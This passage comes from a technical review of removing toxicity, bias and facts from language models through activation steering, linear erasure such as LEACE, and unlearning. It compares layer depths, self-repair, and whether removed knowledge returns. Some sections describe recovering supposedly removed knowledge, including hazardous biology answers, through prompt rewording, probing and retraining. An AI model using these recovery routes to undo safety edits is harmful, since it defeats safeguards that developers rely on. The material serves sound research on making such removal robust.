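Counting from 0, the best layers for steering were 11 to 13 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 and 13 to 15 in Mistral, or 35 to 52% of the way through these 32-layer models. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, they were 17 to 19, or 63 to 70% of the way through. For hallucination, the behaviour closest to misinformation, the best layer was 13 in all three 32-layer models and 18 in Qwen2.5, so steering at layer 13 would be too early in Qwen2.5.

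On new questions, steering raised the probability of the targeted answer by 12.4 points on average, while random directions of the same length had almost no effect. But each of these questions offered only two answers, and the effects did not always carry over to free text. Raj had a language model rate hallucination in longer answers from 0 to 4. The unsteered models averaged 1.86, and steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the average to about 2.08. Sycophancy changed as intended, falling from 2.29 to 1.35 when the models were steered away from it and rising to 2.77 when they were steered towards it.

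The multiple-choice format may also put the last layers at a disadvantage. Suppose an engineer adds the same vector v to every final hidden state h. Ignoring the rescaling step before the output matrix W, the new scores are:

W(h + av) = Wh + aWv

The second term is the same for every question, so it can make the letter A more likely than B, but it cannot favour the sycophantic answer when that answer is A in one question and B in the next. A change in a middle layer can favour the sycophantic answer in both questions, because the remaining layers can turn a tendency to agree with the user into the letter that matches the user's view.

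A swear word, by contrast, uses the same row of the output matrix in every sentence, so a change at the last layer can make it less likely everywhere. This could explain why changes at the last layer worked well against toxic words, while changes at middle layers worked better on questions with lettered options. Neither kind of test can therefore show which depth is best for removing subtle bias or condescension from free text.

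### Choosing a layer before steering

A common rule for choosing a layer without trying them all is to pick the layer that most clearly separates examples with the concept from examples without it. *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on six behaviours in five models. For steering at a single layer, the rule did worse than choosing a layer at random in three of the five models.

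Their results for one trait, conscientiousness, show how much the choice of layer can matter. In Llama-3-8B, steering in the early layers left the model's answers almost unchanged, steering at layer 15 of 32 helped, and steering at some other layers made the model less conscientious than without steering. However, the experiment used the same steering strength at every layer, so some of the layers that did badly might have worked at a different strength.

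Nguyen and colleagues propose a different rule for choosing a layer. At each layer, they subtract one hidden state from the other for every pair of contrasting prompts and treat each difference as a point. They then choose the layer where the shortest network connecting all the points is longest. In Llama-3-8B, this raised the average probability of the intended answer from 77.6% to 83.4%, compared with 80.0% for a random layer and 81.3% for the best earlier method. The choice of layer hardly mattered in Qwen2.5-7B, where all the methods came within half a percentage point of each other.

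Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, recommend steering at layers where the differences between paired prompts point in similar directions. They studied 20 concepts in three models and rated each result on both the presence of the concept and text quality. The best layer varied by concept, so they warn that testing at one fixed layer can make a concept look impossible to steer when it only needs a different layer.

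An automatic search over all layers and nine strengths needed 13.7 trials on average to come within 5% of its best result. When they used their rule to limit the search to the 15 layers with the most similar directions, it needed 8.2 trials, and the final result was almost as good. The restriction noticeably hurt results in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points.

The two rules are almost opposite. Nguyen and colleagues favour layers where the differences are widely spread, and one version of their score measures only how spread out the directions are, whereas Robertson and colleagues favour layers where the directions agree. The studies differ in their models, behaviours and measurements, so each rule may work in the setting where it was tested. A developer can use either rule to choose which layers to test first, but still needs to test them.

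### Why early steering is often weak or disruptive

Early steering may be weak because early layers represent little of the concept. In Mohammad and Bayazıt's experiments, hidden states for harmful prompts showed no clear movement towards harm until about layer 8 of 32. A direction computed at layer 3 may mostly separate prompts that contain telltale words from those that don't. Subtracting it would then have little effect on an insult that the model assembles from ordinary words ten layers later.

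Later layers can also override an early change. If they add the concept to the residual stream several times, an engineer has to make the early change large enough to outweigh all those additions, and a large change in an early layer is likely to damage the model.

The damage occurs because all later computation depends on the early hidden states. Removing a vector that overlaps with grammar or with the subject of the sentence changes the input to every later attention and MLP block, and each block may respond in ways it was not trained to. In the appendix to their toxicity experiments, Singh and colleagues report that perplexity rose sharply when they removed more than about 40% of the toxic component, especially in early and middle layers. Later layers tolerated stronger removal. They state in the main text that perplexity stayed below 10 at every layer and strength, but this is hard to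 reconcile with the same paper's report of a sharp rise when more than 70% was removed.

An early change can also be larger than it looks. The length of a typical hidden state varies with depth, so the same strength can mean different things at different layers. Raj therefore reports a relative strength:

relative strength = length of the added vector / typical length of the hidden state at that layer

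Adding a vector of length 5 to a hidden state is a relative change of 50% if the state has length 10, but only 5% if it has length 100. Across Raj's experiments, higher relative strength correlated with a larger loss in predicting ordinary text (rank correlation 0.82). A comparison that uses the same strength at every layer may therefore change some layers too much and barely affect others.

Steering the first and last layers appears to harm a model's general performance. In their study of influence-weighted steering, Dixon and colleagues also tried steering only the layers in between. This weakened the effect on the target concept, but perplexity was lower and MMLU accuracy higher. They suggest that the first layers need to process the text undisturbed and that changes in the last layers make word choice erratic, but they have not tested this explanation.

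Early interventions can work, however. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to be toxic using an add-on at a single layer, an add-on at any one of layers 1 to 4 or 6 to 8, out of 36, worked better than add-ons trained in all the layers at once. MEMIT also changes facts by editing early MLPs. Both methods use training or optimisation to choose a change based on its effect after the later layers have processed it, whereas a fixed steering vector is computed only from average hidden states. The poor results of early steering are therefore weaker evidence against other kinds of early removal than against simple steering.

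Researchers who use simple steering to choose a layer for a trained edit may choose the wrong one, since the two methods can favour different depths.

### How to design a fair test

A fair test would vary the depth of removal and keep everything else as equal as possible. It would need at least three kinds of target, such as open insults, stereotypes and specific false claims, because removal at the last layer may work for open insults but not for the others. It would also need several model families, since Raj's result for Qwen differed from those for the other three. The test could have six steps.

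1. Refit the removal at every layer. Researchers would use the same examples and the same fitting method each time, and would add random directions of the same relative strength as a control. They should also include a trained edit, because simple vectors may work poorly in early layers for reasons that do not apply to other methods.

2. Compare layers at equal capability loss. For each layer, researchers would raise the strength until the model reached an agreed limit, and then measure how much of the concept remained. Raj chose the layer by its effect on behaviour and considered capability only afterwards, so a layer with a slightly smaller effect and a much lower cost could never win. A fair test would choose layer and strength together.

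3. Set a limit that the data can support. When Raj allowed a loss of only 1 point on three multiple-choice benchmarks, 32 of 56 combinations permitted no steering at all. Of the other 24, only 9 kept both their effect and their capability on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did. The capability tests also need to include free text and reasoning. Under the 3-point limit, perplexity on Wikipedia text still rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on a set of 64 school maths problems fell by 10.2 points.

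4. Include output-level baselines. An external filter leaves perplexity unchanged, but it blocks some harmless answers. To compare it with a change inside the model, researchers could ask people to rate answers to harmless requests without knowing which system produced them, and count a blocked answer as the worst possible one. They should also test every layer both with and without the same detector, because FairSteer and the removal tested by Singh and colleagues both worked better when a detector decided when to act.

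5. Fix all the settings, then test them on new prompts. The answers should be long enough for a claim or an insult to develop, which 10 tokens are not. At least two scorers should rate them, along with a sample of human readers, so that an edit cannot win by avoiding the words that one classifier dislikes.

6. Check whether the concept comes back. Researchers would reword the prompts, translate them, try known ways around safety training, and retrain the altered model on a small amount of text. For each layer, they would report how much of the concept returned as well as how much the removal had taken out.

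The sixth step is essential for judging early removal, because the argument for it is that removal at the source lasts longer and covers more wordings. Removal at an early layer could give a worse first toxicity score than removal at the last layer and still be the better choice if much less of the concept returned. If early layers showed no such advantage after refitting, with equal side effects, the case for preferring them would be much weaker for the concepts tested.

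The full test would be large but feasible. Eight depths, nine strengths, three concepts and four models would make 864 settings, not counting the recovery checks. An automatic search like the one Robertson and colleagues used could find a good strength at each depth with fewer runs, but it should keep testing the early layers even if the first few trials there go badly.

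## How later layers restore a removed concept

After an engineer removes a concept at one layer, later layers may rebuild it from whatever the removal left behind. This can happen in at least four ways during a single forward pass, which is one run of the text through all the layers:

- A backup component takes over. Several attention heads or MLP blocks can often do similar work, and one may contribute more when another stops.
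- A later block recomputes the concept from features that tend to go with it. The hidden state may no longer mark a message as hostile but still contain its topic, its capital letters and the word "you".
- Attention copies the concept from other tokens. This is a risk whenever the removal covers only some positions, such as the last token of the prompt.
- Normalisation enlarges what is left. Before each block and before the output matrix, the model rescales the hidden state to a standard length. Suppose ten components each add one unit in favour of the same word, and the state contains nothing else. Deleting one component leaves nine units, but rescaling to the old length turns them back into ten.

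### The two-token example with one more block

In the earlier example, the hidden state (3, 4) gave an insult a probability of 0.55, and the first number represented toxicity. Suppose the model has one more block before the output matrix, which adds half of the second number to the first. Without any removal, the state becomes (5, 4) and the insult's probability rises to 0.90. If an engineer sets the first number to zero before the block, the block changes (0, 4) to (2, 4), and the probability is 0.31. Setting it to zero after the block gives (0, 4) and a probability of 0.06. Early removal is less effective here because the block recomputes toxicity from the second number, which the removal left unchanged.

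The result reverses if the hidden state has a third number, which starts at 0, and a different block copies the first, toxic number into it, so that (3, 4, 0) becomes (3, 4, 3). In the output matrix, the insult has a weight of 1 on the third number and the neutral word has a weight of 0. Removing the first number after the block leaves (0, 4, 3), and the copy keeps the insult's probability at 0.55. Removing it before the block leaves nothing to copy, so the probability drops to 0.06.

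| When the toxic number is set to zero | Block recomputes toxicity | Block copies toxicity | Block does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Before the block | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| After the block | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Before and after | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

An engineer who recalculated the toxic direction after the block would probably find this copy, because toxic and harmless states would now differ in both the first and third numbers. Late removal fails when the copy takes a form that the recalculation doesn't detect.

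### Deleting parts of a working model

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave 1,209 factual prompts to a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters. They deleted one layer's attention output at a time, replacing it with outputs from other prompts, and measured how far the logit of the model's top token fell. They compared this fall with how much the deleted output had directly raised the logit. In most layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input.

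Later layers compensated for what was removed. When the researchers deleted the attention output of layer 18 on one prompt, the attention block in layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. These two effects were strongest in the middle of the stack, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it does not depend on any one of them, cannot explain this repair because the model was trained without it.

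The 70% figure applies only to contributions that feed directly into the next word. Early attention layers made almost no such contribution, but deleting them still changed the output a lot. So the experiment does not show that later layers would rebuild a concept removed in an early layer. McGrath and colleagues deleted whole attention layers, and they leave open whether later layers also compensate when a single feature is deleted.

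Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, deleted single attention heads in several model families and measured the effect on a broad sample of ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and deleting it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was only partial. The amount varied widely from one token to the next for the same head, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

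Normalisation alone made up for around 30% of a removed head's contribution on average in many layers, though Rushing and Nanda treat that figure as rough. A few neurons made up for much of the rest. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases tested. But the neurons that compensated most changed with the prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron ranked in the top ten on more than 16% of tokens, so a developer could not stop the repair by always deleting the same few neurons.

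Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that many layers each refine the prediction. In this view, if an early head does not perform a task, the signal that triggers it stays in the residual stream, and a later head can respond to it. They support this with the finding that backup heads start to perform the task when given the hidden states that the usual heads receive. Other heads seem to have no backup. If the idea holds for toxicity, deleting the head that helps produce an insult would leave in place whatever in the prompt triggered it.

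### How much of the repair is real

Some apparent repair may involve no new activity. Suppose one component adds 10 to a word's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 7, for a net gain of 3. Deleting the component also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 3 instead of 10, and the model appears to have repaired 70% of the damage.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair in general. They had four chat models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the verdict. A deletion only compares "present" with "absent", so they varied these neurons' signal gradually, from 1 (unaltered) through 0 (no difference between true and false statements) to −1 (reversed). At each strength, they measured how much other units further up the stack contributed to the correct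 verdict, and fitted a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × signal strength

For 68 of 81 units, the slope of the unit's contribution against signal strength was reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. If the units were a backup that switched on only after the signal was lost, their contributions would have stayed flat and then jumped. The slope was negative for 52 of the 68, meaning that they counteracted the verdict neurons in the unaltered model and did so less as the signal weakened.

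Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This does not contradict the 30% figure for deleted heads, since reversing a neuron's signal need not shorten the hidden state. For this task, there is good evidence that self-repair is only the release of existing suppression. But the study covers one kind of question with a one-word answer, and only units whose output favoured or suppressed words such as "true" and "lie". All the verdict neurons were also in the middle or late layers.

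Under either account, removing a source lowers the output by less than the source contributed, so developers face the same immediate problem. The brake account makes the shortfall more predictable, and it may also matter for bias. Zhang and colleagues found neurons, mostly in later layers, that suppress stereotyped answers. If those neurons respond in proportion to the stereotype, removing its source would also weaken their suppression, and measured bias would fall less than expected. This is a guess that neither study tested.

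### Steering that fades

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short stories and rate how happy or sad each one was on a scale from 0 to 10. They trained probes to predict these ratings from the hidden states, then used a probe's weights as a steering vector. Steering towards happiness at layer 8 of 32 changed what the probe detected there, but the change was gone a few layers later and the ratings did not change. Steering at roughly layers 7 to 14 together did change the ratings.

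They attribute the fading to self-repair. However, adding the difference between two groups' average hidden states worked at a single layer. If later layers corrected any unusual emotion, they should have corrected that one too. A simpler explanation is that the probe's weights formed a direction that predicts the rating but that later layers hardly use. Probes at later layers, which have different directions, could then stop detecting the added vector even though it remained in the residual stream. This evidence suggests that an early intervention can fail because its direction is poor, and that the failure will look like repair.

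A model can also recover from steering as it writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked models to explain ordinary topics while steering every generated token towards an unrelated topic. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked how to calculate probability while it was steered with a vector for body positions. It began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, although the steering continued. The table shows how often this happened.

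| Setting | Answers that restarted | Answers that restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, steered at layer 33 of 80 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to stop if it went off topic | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| The same, with 26 related features set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Four smaller models, steered | At most 1.2% | Below 1% |
| No steering | 0% | 0% |

Most of this recovery is probably a reaction to the text already written. When the researchers gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, more often than the steered model did. So the steered model returned to the topic mainly through the finished tokens, rather than through later layers in the same forward pass. Those tokens re-enter the model at the first layer, whichever layer the engineer has changed. Still, the preceding text doesn't fully explain how well the steered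 model stayed on topic after a restart.

These rates come from experiments that added an irrelevant subject, so they may not apply to removing toxicity. Steering away from insults leaves polite text, which gives the model no obvious mistake to correct. McKenzie and colleagues also counted only explicit restarts, so the rates exclude cases where the model returned to the original subject without comment.

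### Removing a property and looking for it again

The most direct test is to remove a property at one layer and look for it in later layers. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this with words' parts of speech (such as noun or verb) in BERT, a 12-layer model that reads a whole sentence at once and predicts words in it. It used INLP (Iterative Nullspace Projection), which trains a linear classifier to detect the property, projects out the directions the classifier uses, and repeats until new classifiers fail. The researchers then ran the remaining layers and trained new classifiers on each one to look for the property.

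When BERT could see the word, its later layers restored most of the property after early removal. Removing it at one of the first seven layers left probes at higher layers only 5.7 to 12.7 percentage points less accurate than usual, while removing it at later layers lowered accuracy by 16.6 to 46.4 points. The pattern reversed when a mask hid the word and BERT had to guess it from the sentence. After removal at layer 2, probes at higher layers reached only 32.7 to 42.1% accuracy.

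A likely reason is that the removal leaves a visible word's identity intact. A later layer that still has "table" in its input can recompute that it is a noun, but it has much less information about a hidden word. An insult in a user's message is like a visible word, while one the model has yet to write is like a hidden word. Early removal might therefore have a more lasting effect on writing insults than on recognising them, although BERT is too different from a modern chat model to establish this.

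INLP also removes much more than its target. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiments on BERT's final hidden states. INLP needed 779 projections to remove grammatical relations, more than the 768 numbers in the hidden state, and accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 8.7%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced accuracy to 4.7%, so the drop under INLP was not evidence that BERT relied on grammar. A more selective method would leave later layers more information to rebuild the concept from, so the recovery figures for early removal may be too low.

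### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) offers such a method. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes a concept undetectable to every linear probe while changing the hidden states as little as possible, on average, over the data used to fit it. It does this by giving all the classes the same average hidden state. A linear probe's average score for a group of texts equals its score for the group's average state, so if toxic and harmless texts have the same average, every linear probe gives the two groups the same average score. No such probe can then have a lower expected loss than a constant guess. The paper proves that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, and calls the result linear guardedness. The formula is

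new h = h − S⁻¹PS(h − m)

Here m is the average hidden state over the texts. S rescales the space so that the states vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions in which the class averages differ, and S⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. Ordinary projection skips the rescaling, so it may remove more of the features that vary with the concept.

Linear guardedness hides a concept from linear classifiers, which is different from suppressing it. Suppose toxic states in the two-token example average (3, 4), harmless ones average (0, 4), the two kinds are equally common, and the two numbers vary independently. LEACE then sets the first number to the overall average, 1.5, in every state. This lowers the insult's probability from 0.55 to 0.21 at the toxic average but raises it from 0.06 to 0.21 at the harmless average. If toxic text were a small share of the data, as it realistically is, the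 overall average would be close to the harmless one and the increase would almost vanish.

LEACE does much less damage to the model than INLP. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed broad parts of speech from BERT, INLP reduced word prediction from 94.1% to 73.0%, while LEACE reduced it only to 90.2%. The *LEACE* paper also repeats the layer-by-layer test on BERT. Erasing parts of speech at a single layer had little effect on the output until layer 8, and the largest effect came at layer 11 of 12. This fits the idea that later layers recover from early erasure, but it could also mean that the model makes little use of the information in its early layers.

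### Why erasure has to start at the first layer

To stop later layers from restoring a concept, an engineer can erase it at every layer. It would not be enough to fit all the erasers to the unaltered model and switch them on together. Erasing at layer 1 changes what layer 2 receives and therefore what it produces, so an eraser fitted to layer 2's old output may miss the concept in the new one. The solution in *LEACE*, which the paper calls concept scrubbing, works upward:

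1. Run sample texts to the first layer, fit LEACE to the hidden states there, and erase the concept.
2. Pass the altered states through that layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to the states that come out, apply it, and continue to the top.

Singh and colleagues instead applied projections across layers 15 to 31, so the first 14 layers could still build the concept.

Concept scrubbing for parts of speech raised LLaMA-7B's error in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. In Pythia-6.9B, the error rose from 0.64 to 3.57, worse than the 2.66 from predicting tokens by their overall frequencies. Almost every sentence depends on parts of speech, so erasing toxicity might raise the error far less, but the paper did not test a narrower concept.

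### Readers that LEACE does not stop

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes, but a language model is nonlinear. Suppose toxic states lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing, and no straight line separates them. A single MLP block can still separate them with two neurons, one with the key (1, 1) and the other with the key (−1, −1). Each toxic state has a dot product of 2 with one of the keys, which activates that neuron, while the harmless states have a dot product of 0 with both. If the neurons share a value vector, the block adds toxicity back to the residual stream as a direction that linear probes can detect. This is another reason to fit a new eraser after every layer.

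Even after a concept is erased at the last layer, the model's output can sometimes reveal it. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use a similar arrangement of four clusters. They prove that, under some restrictive assumptions, a classifier with two answers cannot reveal the erased concept, but that one with more answers sometimes can. If four words have output weights that match the four positions above, the highest-scoring word reveals the position and therefore the toxicity, and two of those words could be insults. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so linear guardedness of its final hidden state does not guarantee clean output.

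*LEACE* shows how a concept can come back through a task with many possible answers. The researchers erased gender from BERT's final hidden states for short biographies, then predicted each person's profession from those states. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised the right profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased states, the gap rose to 0.158, while accuracy changed only from 77.3% to 78.1%.

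### The price of perfect erasure

Perfect erasure would prevent later layers from recovering the concept from the erased state, even by nonlinear computation. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a limit on how much other information can survive. If X is the original hidden state and A is the concept, the erased state can retain at most H(X|A), the uncertainty that remains about X once A is known. Suppose there are eight equally likely states, four toxic and four harmless. Identifying a state takes 3 bits, or 2 if we already know whether it is toxic. An ideal eraser could retain those 2 bits by pairing each toxic state with a harmless one and mapping each pair to its own point.

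The bound assumes a finite set of states, none of which belongs to both groups, and it cannot always be reached. Losing one bit may also make the model much less useful. If an insult and a polite complaint about the same person end up at the same point, the model can no longer tell them apart, so it can't moderate a forum.

Perfect erasure would give early removal its strongest justification. No computation can recover information that is entirely absent from its input, so a concept erased from all the hidden states at layer 5 could not return in layers 6 to 32. But the erasure would have to cover the tokens jointly. In a contemptuous sentence made of ordinary words, each token's early hidden state may contain no contempt, because the contempt arises when attention combines them. An eraser that treats each token separately at layer 5 would then have nothing to remove.

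Erasure also runs into trouble when the concept is associated with something the model needs. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that linear erasure then cannot succeed both overall and within each class of the task. To see why, suppose that 60% of toxic texts but only 10% of harmless ones are about immigration, and the rest are about cooking. Suppose an eraser has made toxic and harmless texts identical on average within each topic. Overall, their averages still differ by

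(0.6 − 0.1) × (average immigration state − average cooking state)

The difference between the toxic and non-toxic averages within a topic is zero only if the two topics also have the same average, in which case no linear probe can tell the topics apart. LEACE makes the overall toxic and non-toxic averages equal, so it has to either destroy the linear signal for the topic or leave toxicity detectable within topics.

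He and colleagues tested this on images. After LEACE, they could still detect hidden attributes within task classes in all four general vision models they tried, across 85 pairs of attributes from photographs of faces. In chest X-rays, they could still detect whether a patient had a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attack on the whole dataset did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. Their version of LEACE, which erases within each class, recovered most of the lost accuracy on the diagnosis, but it needs labels for both the task and the concept. The experiments used stored image embeddings, so they do not show how large the leak would be in a language model. The proof, however, applies to vectors from any source, including hidden states.

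## Whether removed concepts return after new prompts or further training

Later layers can restore a removed concept within a single forward pass. A concept can also return long after the edit, when a user rephrases a question or someone trains the model further. Supporters of early removal expect it to prevent this, because removing a concept at its source should leave nothing to return. Testing this claim requires a way to distinguish a model that has lost a concept from one that has only stopped showing it.

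### Erasing and hiding

*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning, distinguishes methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant only to suppress it. A model has lost the knowledge if it behaves like one retrained from scratch without the unwanted text. Retraining a large model for every removal costs too much, so researchers rely on indirect tests.

- **Rewording.** They ask for the removed fact in other words. A correct answer suggests that the knowledge survived, but wrong answers are informative only about the wordings tried.
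- **Probing.** They train a probe to find the removed content in the hidden states.
- **Training on related text.** They retrain the model on some of the removed facts and test it on the others. If the others return, the model probably still had them, because the new text did not contain them.
- **Training on unrelated text.** A return here is even harder to explain as new learning.

These tests can also appear to reveal knowledge that a model doesn't have. Ren and colleagues describe an attack on a model's input vectors that is powerful enough to make the model produce text it has never seen. A recovered answer is therefore convincing evidence that knowledge was hidden rather than removed only if a model that never knew the answer does clearly worse on the same test.

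Ren and colleagues conclude that many methods meant to remove knowledge probably suppress it instead. Models unlearned with gradient ascent could no longer answer an ordinary question when it was placed next to one about a forgotten subject. In experiments with invented authors, the hidden states for forgotten authors were far from those for authors the model had never been trained on. If the model had lost its knowledge of the forgotten authors, it should process both groups alike. It seems instead to detect the forgotten subject and then answer badly.

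### Eight methods under rewording

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B answered 66.5% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) lowered the score to about 30%, but one irrelevant change to the prompt raised it to 57.3%, which is more than three-quarters of the way from guessing to the original score. Probes also found the answers in the model's hidden states when the changed prompt was used.

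No rewording had a comparable effect on the other seven methods. Three of them, including RMU, left the models' general knowledge roughly intact. The other four reduced it, so rewording may have had less effect partly because the models had become worse at answering questions in general.

After RMU, only 40% of the model's answers were in the requested format, but about 40% of those were correct, well above chance. Some knowledge may have survived, or the model may have kept to the format mainly on questions it could answer from general knowledge. Probes found nothing useful in its hidden states, which favours the second explanation.

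A model that withstands reworded prompts may still relearn a removed subject when it is trained further. In experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Shilov and colleagues, RMU models relearned a removed subject much faster than models trained with the best filtering methods.

### Deleted facts in the middle of the stack

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tried to recover deleted facts from an edited model. They took 587 factual questions that GPT-J answered correctly and used ROME at layer 6 of 28 to make it give a meaningless reply to each. Nearly all the edits succeeded when judged by the output. But when they read the intermediate layers with the logit lens, the deleted answer was among their 20 best candidates 38% of the time, and they found it with a single guess 18% of the time. Rewording the question recovered the answer within 20 guesses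 29% of the time.

Layer 6 is an early layer in GPT-J, so these edits are a fair example of early removal. The old answer still appeared after layer 6, often ranking high for a few layers and then disappearing before the output.

The researchers then kept the edit at layer 6 but added a second goal, to make the predictions in intermediate layers as uncertain as possible. This reduced recovery from the hidden states to 2.4%, so the goal of an edit can matter a great deal even when its depth stays the same. However, rewording the questions still recovered 28% of the answers. Including reworded questions in the edit helped only when the test used exactly the same rewordings. More aggressive edits also helped, but they lowered accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 points.

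MEMIT, applied to layers 5 to 7, hid facts less well than ROME. On a second set of questions, Patil and colleagues recovered 89% of the deleted answers from the hidden states of the MEMIT-edited model. They suggest that spreading an edit over several layers may leave more traces of the deleted fact, or that MEMIT's edits were weaker.

When ROME replaced a true answer with a false one, the true answer was still among the 20 candidates more than 99% of the time on the first set of facts and up to 45% of the time on the second. If a developer uses ROME to correct a misconception, the model may output the right answer while the misconception remains readable in its hidden states.

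### Neurons that learn to suppress knowledge

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, offer an explanation for why unlearned facts come back. They measured how much each neuron contributes to a forgotten answer:

contribution = activation × effect of a small change in the activation on the answer's probability

Positive contributions support the answer and negative ones work against it. If unlearning erased a fact, the positive contributions should shrink. In most of the models the researchers examined, unlearning increased the negative contributions more than it reduced the positive ones, leaving much of the support for the answer in place. They call the neurons responsible for this increase "spurious unlearning neurons". This fits the earlier studies of DPO, in which the value vectors that add toxicity barely changed during training.

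Their own method, SSIUU, adds a penalty during unlearning whenever negative contributions grow, so that training has to weaken the support instead. To compare it with other methods, they made two models with 3 billion parameters forget facts about celebrities. They then retrained each model either on a tenth of the forgotten facts or on 1,000 unrelated instructions, and tested it on forgotten facts that the new text did not contain. All the models scored 0% before retraining. These are the scores afterwards for six of the methods:

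| Unlearning method | Llama-3.2, related facts | Llama-3.2, unrelated text | Qwen-2.5, related facts | Qwen-2.5, unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68% | 17% | 53% | 64% |
| Gradient ascent, with training on facts to keep | 48% | 33% | 28% | 23% |
| DPO | 32% | 15% | 48% | 36% |
| NPO, a gentler form of gradient ascent | 18% | 19% | 23% | 18% |
| RMU | 53% | 14% | 42% | 24% |
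| SSIUU | 15% | 13% | 5% | 13% |

The results for related facts are good evidence that several methods hide knowledge. Gradient ascent and RMU are the clearest cases, because more than 40% of the untrained facts came back in both models.

The results of training on unrelated text are less convincing than Yang and colleagues suggest. They give 33% as the score for random answers, so a rise from 0% to 15 or 20% does not show that a model has recovered the removed concept. It may only be avoiding the right option less often. Gradient ascent in Qwen-2.5 is the only case in the table where training on unrelated text raised the score far above 33%.

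SSIUU did best in every column. Its penalty applies to neurons throughout the model rather than at a particular depth. Its success suggests that unlearning lasts longer when it weakens the neurons that support an answer, wherever they are.

### Does an earlier edit last longer?

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a very small model (four layers and about 810,000 parameters) to complete one secret sentence with near certainty. They then edited different parts of the model to remove the secret. After each edit, they trained the model on the secret again and measured how quickly the probability it gave the secret rose above 90%.

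| Part edited | Training steps until the secret returned |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Value matrix (in an attention block) | 1 |
| MLP block | 3 |
| Value matrix and MLP block | 3 |
| Embeddings | 2 |

The secret returned within three training steps after every edit. The figure for the unedited model is puzzling, since that model had already learned the secret and should have needed no training. The table also lacks a model that was never trained on the secret. A small model might learn one short new sentence almost as fast, so the quick return alone does not prove that the edits had left the secret in place.

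A probe detected the secret in the edited model perfectly, but such a score is easy to reach with only one secret to detect. Rupa and Andy therefore trained a second model on nine secrets and tested whether a probe could recognise a secret it had not been trained on. After MEMIT cut the model's recall from 98% to below 0.01%, the probe was still 100% accurate. They also trained the model to imitate another one that had never memorised the secrets. The imitator stopped reciting them and produced text similar to the other model's, but the probe could still detect that it had once memorised them. It reached 92% on the imitator's hidden states, compared with at most 66% on those of the other model.

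The probe did fall to chance after one intervention, in which Rupa and Andy set the embeddings of the secret's tokens to zero. If this is the same embedding edit as in the table, the secret still returned in two steps, so a failed probe would not guarantee that a removal will last.

Training the edited model on unrelated text for 50 steps did not restore the secret, whose probability never rose above 0.3%. An edit like this could therefore survive ordinary further training but not an attacker who already has the secret text.

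These results do not support the claim that earlier edits last longer. The embeddings come before every layer, but the embedding edit lasted only two steps, one fewer than the MLP edit and no more than the unedited model needed. The value edit, which was the fastest to reverse, appears to have targeted a single attention head in the first layer that causal tracing had identified as the source of the recall. However, the experiment compared different kinds of components and did not make the same edit at several depths. Four layers are also too few for a meaningful comparison of early and late removal, so the claim remains open.

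The experiment on athletes by Guo and colleagues is still the best evidence for the claim. But in that experiment, training the whole model worked about as well as editing the early lookup layers, so the early-layer edits' advantage over edits guided by causal tracing may have come from avoiding a bad location.

### Concepts that come back in a different layer

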